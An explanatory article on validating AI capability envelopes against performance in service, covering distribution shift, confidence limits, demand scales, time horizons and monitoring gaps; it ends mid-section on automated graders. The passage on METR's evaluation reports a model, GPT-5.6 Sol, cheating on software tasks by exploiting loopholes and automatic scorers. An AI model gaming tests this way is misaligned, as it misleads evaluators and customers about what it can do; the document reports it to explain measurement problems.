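# Validating an AI system's predicted capability envelope against its performance in service when conditions have shifted

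## What a capability envelope is and what validating it means

A capability envelope is a forecast of where an AI system will work and how well. Before release, a developer lists the conditions the system is likely to meet (kinds of task, groups of users, weather, lighting) and predicts how often the system will err in each. The conditions with a low enough predicted error rate form the envelope, much as a flight envelope marks the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can safely fly. Validating the envelope means comparing these predictions with the errors that occur after release, when the system handles real cases in proportions the developer does not control. The comparison is hard to interpret because a system that errs more often than forecast may be worse than its developer thought, or it may be handling harder cases than anyone expected, and operators often don't keep the records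 needed to tell which.

Validating an envelope means making that comparison. Machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean evaluating a model repeatedly during training in order to tune the training algorithm, while software engineers use it to mean an independent check that a system meets its users' needs (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, 2019). Both of these uses concern the system itself, whereas validating an envelope tests the forecast of how the system will perform. A system that fails in fog as often as its developer predicted has a valid envelope, even if it fails too often to be useful there. The nearest established practice is probably what the US Air Force calls evaluation, which emphasizes comparing expected with actual performance, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled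 Systems* (2023).

### Error rates by condition

For each condition $c$, the developer predicts an error rate $r(c)$, the share of cases of that kind that the system will get wrong. The tolerance $\tau$ is the highest error rate the user will accept. The envelope is the set of conditions for which $r(c) \le \tau$, together with the predicted rate in each.

A developer might predict that an image-reading system will make errors in 5% of cases in good light and 20% in poor light. A customer who tolerates 10% errors will put only good light inside the envelope, while one who tolerates 25% will include both. The two customers can agree on the predicted rates even though they disagree about what is acceptable, and service data can support or contradict only the predicted rates.

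*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition under the name "validity envelope". Within the envelope, the system's expected performance must reach a stated level, and forecasts of that performance must be accurate to within a stated loss. A region where the system does well but nobody can predict when it will fail is therefore outside the envelope.

The same paper illustrates why an average test score is no substitute. Six imaginary self-driving systems all have an expected performance of 62.5%. A forecaster can predict the first system's failures quite well from how winding the road is, and the second's from how foggy it is. Predicting failures of the third and fourth requires both facts, and the last two show no simple pattern. A passenger setting off into fog on a straight road has good reason to care which system is driving, but the average doesn't help them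 choose.

The assessor must judge how finely to divide the conditions. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with cooperating language models, the assessor groups possible requests of about equal difficulty, using features such as the type of task and the evidence available. Any such group still contains variation. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. "Poor light" likewise covers both dusk and near darkness. The rate $r(c)$ is therefore an average over finer conditions, and it can change if their proportions change.

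### The operational design domain

The envelope is easy to confuse with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate. The latter term comes from automated driving, and its usual definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), refers to conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition that covers any AI-based system.

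A design domain specifies the conditions a system should accept, while a capability envelope predicts where it will perform well. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set acceptable limits for a railway inspection system on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far a part may sit from its expected place in the picture (5 millimetres). These limits define which images the system should accept, but not its error rate at 29 degrees. A system may perform badly under some conditions inside its design domain, or perform well under some conditions outside it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes one way to find out, which is to start from the design domain and measure how performance degrades near and beyond its edges.

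Design domains also tend to be incomplete. Christensen and colleagues call them approximations of real conditions, because engineers can often state the range of a single parameter but can hardly define in advance how parameters interact when factors like weather are involved. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), limits set for the whole vehicle or aircraft also do not always match limits in the data that a learned component receives. For example, a rule that limits driving to daytime does not prevent the camera from capturing dark images in a tunnel.

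The vocabulary in this area is unsettled. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the declared range of acceptable behaviours, which is closer to a specification. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) uses "competence envelope" for the operating conditions in which both a system's predictions and its explanations are trustworthy.

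### The weighted average

Neither the envelope nor the design domain contains any information about how often each condition occurs. Reliability engineers call that the operational profile. Two such mixes matter here: the test distribution $P$, the mix of cases on which the developer estimated the envelope, and the service distribution $Q$, the mix the system meets after release. If $Q(c)$ is the share of service cases that fall in condition $c$, the error rate in service is

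$$R_Q = \sum_c Q(c)\, r(c).$$

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to image classifiers. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates the error rate in each, and sums the rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs in use. The equation is true by arithmetic when $r(c)$ is the true error rate, but it becomes a forecast when $r(c)$ is the rate the developer predicted. That forecast can fail because the predicted rates, the assumed mix of inputs, or both are wrong.

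A test score is the same sum with $P$ in place of $Q$. Ordinary accuracy testing therefore depends on the test set being representative of use. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may not be, because developers normally collect balanced data so that a model learns every category.

The weights can matter a great deal. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two language models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions while varying the assumed share of one set from 10% to 90%. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set and 55.2% on the other, so a simple weighted average gives about 87% for a user whose questions are 90% of the first kind and about 59% for a user whose questions are 90% of the second. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 varied much less across the mixes. The mixes were illustrative and did not come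 from measurements of real use.

In the image-reading system's tests, 90% of the images were taken in good light and 10% in poor light, and the developer expects the same proportions in service.

| Light | Predicted error rate | Expected share of cases | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 90% | 4.5 points |
| Poor | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| All cases | | 100% | 6.5% |

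### How service can differ from the tests

Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. Statisticians distinguish several kinds by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives an example in which shoppers' habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods do not. In the weighted average, the weights $Q(c)$ change and the $r(c)$ stay the same, provided each condition is narrow enough to contain no important variation.

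Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. An epidemic causes this, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of healthy people cough, however common the infection is. When 1% of the population is infected, about 7.5% of those who cough are infected. When 20% is infected, two thirds of those who cough are, so the best guess about a coughing patient changes from healthy to infected.

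In concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. The same survey gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A classifier that gives the old answer to the same image is now wrong, so $r(c)$ rises although neither the system nor the image has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the input distribution can stay the same during concept shift, in which case a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect the change.

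These categories assume that the relevant facts are recorded. An unmeasured condition is one that affects performance but isn't recorded in service. Engineers call it an unobserved disturbance. For example, a developer may have controlled the lighting of every test image but receive no lighting data from customers. Such gaps make the categories hard to tell apart. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* discusses unmeasured factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Age is an example, since it raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke. If a clinic's patients are older than before and its records omit age, the same blood-pressure reading will go with a higher risk of stroke, and an analyst will conclude that the relation between input and outcome has changed. If the records included age, the analyst might find only that the patients were older.

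### The puzzle, and three questions inside it

Suppose the image-reading system has been in service for some months. Reviewers have compared many of its outputs with verified answers and found errors in 9.5% of them, too far above the predicted 6.5% to be explained by chance. Nobody recorded the light. The developer may have been wrong about how the system performs in good or poor light, or the system may have met a different mix of light from the one in the tests.

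It helps to ask separately whether the input has changed, whether performance has changed, and whether the envelope was wrong, because the answers can differ.

Inputs can change while measured performance holds steady. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed a classifier across 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 appeared. A detector that compared images and model outputs over time, without access to the diagnoses, picked up the arrival of the disease after some delay. The classifier's average score for ranking diseased above healthy images barely changed, so someone watching only that score would have missed an obvious change in the patients. The detector's alert, seen without the score, might have led someone to assume that performance had declined.

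Whether performance has changed depends on the measure. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to flag patients at risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithm's scores from 2016 with those from 2020, using a threshold that flagged the top tenth of patients. The share of flagged patients who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while overall accuracy did not drift notably.

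The cause is harder to pin down. Nineteen of the algorithm's input variables had shifted markedly, but the drift remained when the researchers retrained it without the variables they suspected. Over the same period, the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. By the study's counts, the algorithm caught about 48% of affected patients in both years, and at that rate the rarer outcome alone would lower the share to about 14.4%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from there being fewer admissions and deaths to find, rather than from the algorithm getting worse at finding them. The pandemic makes it harder to explain why there were fewer.

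The third question, about the envelope, concerns the individual rates $r(c)$. A change in the overall error rate does not answer it, because the overall rate also depends on the mix. A rate that was correct at release may also become wrong after a concept shift, so a developer who checks only whether the forecast holds today cannot tell whether an incorrect rate was already wrong at release or became wrong later.

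### Refuting an envelope and confirming one

An envelope is a claim about every condition in it, so results from a single condition can refute it. If reviewers collected enough images they knew were taken in poor light and found errors in 35% of them, the predicted rate of 20% would be wrong for current service, whatever the mix of conditions. A rate of 12% would also contradict the prediction, but a customer who tolerates up to 25% would have no reason to move poor light outside the envelope.

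Confirming an envelope takes much more than a matching average, which is weak support because errors in the predictions for different conditions can cancel. If the true rates were 6% in good light and 11% in poor light, the expected mix of 90% good light and 10% poor light would still produce the predicted 6.5% overall, even though both predictions were wrong. An evaluator has to check each condition separately, and the rare ones supply few cases.

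A model can perform exactly as predicted in every tested condition and still fail in others. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that are identical except that the second also responds to a feature, such as a sensor channel, that is always zero in the test data. Both models give the same outputs on every test case, so accuracy, calibration and any other measure computed from those outputs are also the same. If the feature becomes active in service, the second model makes errors that the first does not, and its accuracy can fall below the first model's by any chosen margin under 50 percentage points. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but how many released systems resemble the second model is an empirical question. The National Academies do regard it as certain that deployed models will meet operational conditions absent from their training data.

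## Estimating the envelope before release

To estimate an envelope, a developer chooses the variables that define its conditions, runs tests across their values, and fits an error rate $r(c)$ for each condition $c$. Each rate comes from a limited number of trials, so the developer also calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. The developer includes a condition in the envelope only if that upper limit is within the customer's tolerance $\tau$.

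A condition variable is useful if it affects the error rate and operators can record it in service. Each added variable multiplies the number of combinations to test. Five variables with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, and running 200 trials of each would take more than 200,000 tests with verified answers. Developers therefore test only some combinations, or fit a formula that uses results from one condition to help estimate the error rates in similar ones.

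### Confidence limits for one condition

Suppose the developer of the image-reading system tests it on 200 images in good light and finds 10 errors. The estimate is 5%, but a system with a somewhat higher true rate could easily have produced the same result by luck. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the error rate $u$ at which 10 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{200}{k}u^k(1-u)^{200-k}=0.05.$$

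The upper limit on the error rate is about 8.3%. A customer who tolerates 10% errors can include good light in the envelope, but one who tolerates 7% can't yet, even though the estimated rate is 5%. If the developer ran 500 trials and found 25 errors, the estimate would still be 5%, but the limit would fall to just under 7%.

A condition can therefore be outside the envelope because the system does badly there or because the developer ran too few tests to know. The second problem is common in rare conditions. At the expected mix of nine good-light images to every poor-light one, a test set with 200 good-light images would have only about 22 poor-light ones. Four errors among those 22 would give an estimated error rate of 18% and an upper limit of about 37%, which is too high for a customer who tolerates 25%. With 50 errors in 250 poor-light trials, the estimate would be 20% and the upper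 limit just under 25%. Testing extra poor-light images doesn't distort the forecast for the whole system, because the weighted average uses each condition's expected share of service cases, not its share of the tests.

A 95% limit is also too low one time in twenty, which matters when an envelope has many conditions. If 40 conditions all had true error rates just above the tolerance, the developer would expect to admit about two by mistake. To be 95% sure of admitting none, the developer could divide the 5% risk equally among the 40 conditions. The limit for 10 errors in 200 trials would then rise from 8.3% to about 11.5%, and the customer who tolerates 10% would have to exclude good light from the envelope.

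The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. Ten batches of 20 near-identical photographs contain much less information than 200 separate scenes, and a developer who treats them as equivalent will report a limit that is too low.

### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation methods put new tests where the boundary of the envelope is least certain. If the tolerance is 10%, it makes little sense to run most of the tests in conditions where the error rate is obviously 2% or 60%. A level set is the set of points at which a function takes a given value. Here the function is the error rate and the value is the tolerance.

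The developer begins with a few tests spread across the conditions and fits a statistical model to them. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions have similar error rates and gives wider margins of error where there are few tests nearby. For each condition the model supplies an estimate $\hat r(c)$ and a margin $m(c)$. If $\hat r(c)+m(c)\le\tau$, the condition is inside the envelope. If $\hat r(c)-m(c)>\tau$, it is outside. Everything else is undecided, and the next test goes to the condition with the highest value of

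$$s(c)=m(c)-|\hat r(c)-\tau|.$$

Suppose the model estimates an error rate of 5% ± 3 points in bright light, 11% ± 4 at dusk and 20% ± 6 in near darkness. With a tolerance of 10%, the scores (the margin of error minus the estimate's distance from the tolerance) are −2, 3 and −4. The developer tests at dusk because it has the highest score. Near darkness has the widest margin of error, but even its lowest plausible rate, 14%, is above the tolerance. The developer then refits the model and repeats the process until few conditions remain undecided.

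Concentrating tests near the boundary saves tests when the customer only needs to know where the boundary is. But it leaves rough estimates of the error rates elsewhere, and validation suffers because forecasting the overall error rate requires a good estimate in every common condition. The assumption of smoothness can also fail. A system might read images well at every brightness except one at which the lamps flicker, and a method that had classified the surrounding conditions as safe might never test there. Some developers may therefore want to reserve part of the test budget for conditions chosen at random.

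### Capability analysis

Manufacturers use a capability index to measure the margin by which a process stays within its specification, such as the maximum width allowed for a bolt. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this index to AI systems.

Their method starts with a business requirement stated as a number, for example that a fraud detector must catch at least 95% of frauds. A domain expert then helps to divide cases into groups that might affect performance, such as regions or types of transaction, and the evaluator samples at random within each group. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator uses bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples with replacement from the test results and recalculating the score for each. For an error rate with an upper specification limit $\tau$, the index is

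$$C=\frac{\tau-\hat r}{u-\hat r},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated rate and $u$ is now the upper end of the bootstrap interval. An index above 1 means that the whole interval is within the limit. Albertini and colleagues call a system unacceptable below 1 and excellent above 2.

For 10 errors in 200 trials (5%), the upper end of a 95% bootstrap interval is about 8%. With a tolerance of 10%, the index is $(10-5)/(8-5)$, or about 1.7, and with a tolerance of 7% it is about 0.7. The index leads to the same decisions as the upper confidence limit, but managers may find its scale easier to read.

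The scale can mislead, though, because manufacturers usually divide by the variation between individual products, which more testing does not reduce, whereas the bootstrap interval shrinks as the sample grows. A developer who ran four times as many tests and found the same 5% error rate would roughly double the index without changing the system. A score above 2 is strong evidence that the average error rate is within the limit, but weak evidence of how far below the limit that rate is.

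The method samples the groups in their real proportions and produces one index for the whole mix. One of the two industrial systems in the study estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms, and its specification requires acceptable estimates for at least 70% of images. A system could meet that requirement while failing on nearly every image in a rare condition, so the evaluator has to calculate the index separately for each group to obtain an envelope. Albertini and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who generally found the method suitable. The interviews are evidence that engineers might use it, but they don't show whether systems that pass go on to meet their limits in service.

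### Demand scales for language models

A general-purpose language model may get a tax question followed by a request for a poem, so it is much less obvious how to divide up its work than that of a system that reads images, where light is an obvious variable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by how much it demands of anyone who attempts it.

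Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and modelling other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A question with ten easy additions takes more work than one with a single addition and leaves more chances for error, but it requires no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth variable records how hard it is to guess the answer, so that multiple-choice questions don't make a model look better than it is.

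Demand levels run from 0 to "5 or more". In one example, a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look is about level 4 on modelling minds and level 0 on quantitative reasoning. The researchers spaced the levels by a rule of thumb that each step up should cut the share of people who can answer by a factor of about ten. They did not calibrate the scales against human test results.

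OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 published benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its agreement with a consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report similar agreement for DeepSeek-V3 and somewhat worse agreement for a much smaller model.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They plot success against demand and fit an S-shaped logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural-science knowledge. A customer who tolerates only 10% errors would have to use the lower demand level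 at which the curve gives a 90% chance of success.

This separates the model's performance in each condition from the mix of conditions. Llama answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would be a covariate shift. Zhou and colleagues point out that it would bring Llama's average below 40% but leave its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, unchanged.

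The researchers also trained a predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor uses the 19 ratings for a question to estimate the probability that its model will answer correctly. The researchers compared these predictors with a fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question. They tested both methods on questions from familiar tasks, from tasks held out of the training data, and from whole benchmarks held out of it.

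The ranking score is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. The averages below cover 15 models and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Questions | Ranking score from demands | Calibration error from demands | Ranking score from full text | Calibration error from full text |
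|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.84 | 4 points |
| From held-out tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.79 | 8 points |
| From held-out benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 0.69 | 12 points |

The demand ratings had no advantage in ranking familiar questions, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. This is some evidence that they describe what makes questions hard, whereas the full-text predictor seems to have relied partly on features of particular benchmarks. A cruder predictor that averaged the meanings of the words in a question fell to 0.48 on held-out benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing.

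On held-out benchmarks, the ranking score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough to challenge the strongest models. They expect wider coverage to close the gap, which is plausible but untested. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers already had to extrapolate some of their abilities beyond level 5. For stronger models released since, more of the boundary probably lies beyond the hardest questions in the collection.

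Service is also likely to be a harder test than a held-out benchmark. The researchers left out tasks with long answers or more than one correct answer, though people often ask language models to do them. They also removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two automated graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. A calibration error of 4 points may be small enough for choosing between two models, but it could easily put a condition on the wrong side of a 10% tolerance.

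Average scores are easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicted hidden scores from known ones with a median error of 4.6 points. A developer can use such predictions to skip expensive tests, but a benchmark average doesn't show which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

### Matching demands to workplace tasks

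In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to jobs. They use a different set of 18 capabilities, in four families: memory, executive control, understanding objects and space, and social communication. They profiled six AI systems on benchmark questions rated for these demands, and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. They then combined the two to score each system's suitability for each workplace activity. The systems' profiles varied more across capabilities than across model families, and most activities relied on a similar core of capabilities.

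These scores are not error rates, and the study does not present them as such. Employees rated how much each capability matters, not how much of it a task requires. Working memory might be essential to taking telephone orders, yet a modest amount could be enough, so a weighted score would favour a system with an excellent memory that the job may not need. Spatial reasoning might play a small part in planning a warehouse, but that part could be beyond any current system, and a weighted score might hide a weakness that would make the system fail at the job.

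Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate real workplace tasks with the rubrics they used for the benchmarks, but they judged this impractical because it would require either a suitable dataset for each job or employees willing to rate many individual tasks. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot. A developer would still have to measure error rates in the pilot to estimate an envelope for one of those applications.

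### Task length as the only variable

An envelope can also have a single variable. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do with little human help, uses task length, which it measures by timing people with relevant expertise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

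Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fitting procedure. Each model attempts each task around eight times, and a logistic regression then predicts success from the logarithm of the human time $t$. The fitted curve can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted error rate $r(t)$ is one minus this probability. A customer who tolerates 50% errors will put every task shorter than $h$ inside the envelope.

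Most customers want better than 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which on this curve is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours if $\beta$ is 1 and one hour if $\beta$ is 0.6. At 90% reliability, the figures fall to about 67 minutes and 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different envelopes for a customer who needs reliable work. The higher the required reliability, the more the estimate depends on the curve's shape being right at its upper end, where failures are few.

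At the long end, estimates are limited by the length of the tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Beyond that the curve is an extrapolation, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This suggests that the measure is fairly stable when the software tasks change, at least for models whose horizons the tasks can measure.

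The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a capability estimate can also depend heavily on what counts as success. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. R&D World gives the results under that rule and two alternatives.

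| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Discarding them also biases the estimate if the remaining runs are unrepresentative, which they may be if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

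Counting cheating as failure seems right for a customer who wants the work done properly. Even then, 11.3 hours is a good forecast only if Sol cheats as often in service as it did in the tests. A customer's task may lack the automatic scorer that a model can exploit in a test. Without a loophole, Sol might do the work properly and succeed on longer tasks, or it might fail. Treating the presence of a loophole as a test condition and varying it would show which happens.

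### Variables that nobody varied

METR's tasks vary widely in length, but nearly all involve software engineering or research. METR acknowledges that AI capabilities differ greatly between types of task, and applied a less detailed version of its method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. A horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how a system will do on a two-hour accounting task, however many software tasks it is based on. Even within software, evaluators need records from real use to check whether success falls with task length as it did in METR's tests.

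Every method of estimating an envelope has this weakness. Let $v$ stand for a variable that the developer left out, such as whether the camera lens is clean. The error rate in a condition is an average over its values:

$$r(c)=\sum_v \Pr(v\mid c)\,r(c,v).$$

If every test used a clean lens, the developer measured $r(c,\text{clean})$ and learned nothing about $r(c,\text{dirty})$. Suppose the image-reading system makes errors on 5% of good-light images with a clean lens and 30% with a dirty one. If a fifth of the good-light images in service come from dirty lenses, the error rate in good light will be 10%. This exceeds the 8.3% upper limit, even though the developer calculated that limit correctly. Testing more clean-lens images doesn't help. With 20,000 of them and the same 5% error rate, the limit would be about 5.3%, but the error rate in service would still be 10%.

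Holding out whole benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a partial check. Benchmarks differ in many ways that the 19 ratings don't record, so the fall in the ranking score from 0.84 to 0.75 gives some idea of how much those differences matter. The check covers only differences among the 20 benchmarks. All of them are text-only, for instance, so the results don't indicate performance on images.

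A developer can reduce the problem by varying test conditions that are not part of the envelope. Testing with several cameras, some with dirty lenses, would give an error rate for good light that includes some of the variation found in use, although the result would still depend on how many lenses were dirty. Developers of language models can replay past production conversations through a new model, which brings in variables that nobody thought to list. Publishing what stayed fixed during testing also helps. If the developer had stated that every lens was clean, an operator who later found too many errors in good light would know to inspect the cameras.

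## What monitoring in service records and what it leaves out

To compare an envelope with performance in service, an evaluator needs records of the inputs, the outputs, the correct answers (labels) and the conditions, plus a count of all cases, including those in which nothing went wrong. The reviewers of the image-reading system had all of these except the conditions, because nobody recorded the light. Many operators have far fewer of these records.

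| Record | What an evaluator uses it for | Why operators often lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Checking whether cases resemble the tests | Privacy rules or storage costs stop them keeping the data |
| Outputs | Seeing what the system did on its own | Staff fix mistakes before saving the result |
| Labels | Deciding whether an output was right | The answers arrive late, or only for some cases |
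| Conditions | Estimating a separate error rate for each | No sensor or form captures them |
| Count of all cases | Turning a number of failures into a rate | They log only complaints and incidents |

An operator who logs only complaints doesn't know how many cases the system handled. If complaints about the image-reading system rise from 40 in March to 80 in April, the system may have got worse, or customers may have submitted twice as many images. The same problem arises within each condition. Forty failures in poor light match the predicted error rate of 20% if the system read 200 images in poor light, but the rate is only 10% if it read 400. Operators therefore have to record the light for successes as well as failures, or at least for a random sample of all images.

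### Late, selective and corrected outcomes

After release, labels for clinical AI systems are often delayed, costly or unavailable (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). Some delays are unavoidable. The Veterans Health Administration's algorithm forecasts admissions and deaths 90 days ahead, so nobody can fully measure the accuracy of its January forecasts until April.

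Delay also biases the early results, because bad outcomes become known first. The hospital learns of an admission on the day it happens, but it can't confirm that a patient has stayed well until the 90 days are over. After 30 days, the only patients with known outcomes are those who were admitted or died. An analyst who calculated accuracy from these patients alone would find every warning correct. The analyst has to wait until the whole group reaches day 90, or use statistical methods that allow for unfinished cases.

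Some outcomes are never recorded because people investigate only the cases that the system flags. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags 200 of 10,000 payments, and investigators find that 150 of those were fraudulent. The bank knows that a quarter of its alarms were false, but it doesn't know how many of the other 9,800 payments were fraudulent. The detector caught three quarters of all fraud if there were 50 such payments, but only a quarter if there were 450. Customers will report some of the missed frauds, but probably the large and obvious ones. Investigating a random sample of unflagged payments would give the bank a fair estimate of how many frauds the detector missed.

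Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a nurse calls a patient the algorithm has flagged and the call prevents an admission, the prediction will look like a false alarm in the records. The algorithm will therefore appear less accurate as nurses prevent more of the admissions it predicts.

Corrections by staff usually have the opposite effect and make a system look better than it is. Suppose the image-reading system performs exactly as its developer predicted, with errors in 5% of good-light images and 20% of poor-light ones. Staff know that poor light causes trouble, so they check only the poor-light images and fix 80% of the errors before saving the results. The saved results then contain errors in 4% of poor-light images and 5% of good-light ones. An evaluator who used them would conclude that the system works slightly better in poor light, and might advise the operator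 to stop checking. To avoid this, the operator has to save the system's original output along with the corrected version. Even then, the edits are imperfect labels, since staff miss some errors and also change some correct answers for style.

### Users choose which tasks to hand over

Users of a general-purpose system also affect its success rate by choosing what to ask it. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic, succeeds in real use. They sampled a million conversations from the chat service Claude.ai and a million exchanges from Anthropic's programming interface (API), which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude judged whether it had succeeded at each task and estimated how long the task would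 have taken a person working alone.

The researchers averaged these figures for each kind of work, fitted a straight line relating success to task length, and found the length at which the line crosses 50%. They compared the results with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as the main model in the sample.

| Source of tasks | Length of task at which success is 50% |
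|---|---|
| METR's software tests | 2 hours |
| Requests through the API | 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | about 19 hours, by extrapolation |

Appel and colleagues don't conclude from the table that METR's forecast was far too pessimistic, because METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, whereas users bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. People on Claude.ai can also divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, while each API record contains a single request and its response. The kinds of work differ too, since Claude's users ask for much besides software.

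Users' choices about which tasks to hand over can greatly affect a model's success rate in service. Suppose half of all four-hour tasks are routine and half are novel, and a model succeeds on 80% of the routine ones and 20% of the novel ones. A test that samples both kinds equally will give a success rate of 50%. But if users who know the model's weaknesses hand over 90% of their routine tasks and only 10% of their novel ones, its success rate in service will be 74%.

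Now suppose a better model succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 50% of novel ones. Users trust it with 90% of the tasks of each kind, and the success rate in service falls to 70%, even though the new model is better at both. Appel and colleagues warn that a stronger model might show no improvement on their chart, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of similar tasks.

Users' choices change the service distribution $Q$. This does a lot of harm if task length is the only recorded condition, because "four-hour tasks" then means something different in the tests and in service. The harm is small if the envelope has separate error rates for routine and novel tasks and the operator records which kind each task was. An employer who read the 19-hour figure as a property of the model, and assigned it every task of up to 19 hours, would probably see many more failures than Claude.ai's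 users did. It would be safer to estimate the failure rate by giving the model a random sample of the employer's tasks, including ones that staff would normally keep for themselves.

Forecasts and service records can also use different units. METR scores whole tasks. Some of the API records come from the middle of a longer piece of work, and Anthropic has no data linking one request to the next. If a task needs ten requests and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. The 95% is therefore not comparable with a forecast for whole tasks.

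### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Few operators can afford to have people check every output, so many use a language model or another program to look for failures. These automated graders make mistakes, so the share of outputs they flag can differ from the actual error rate.

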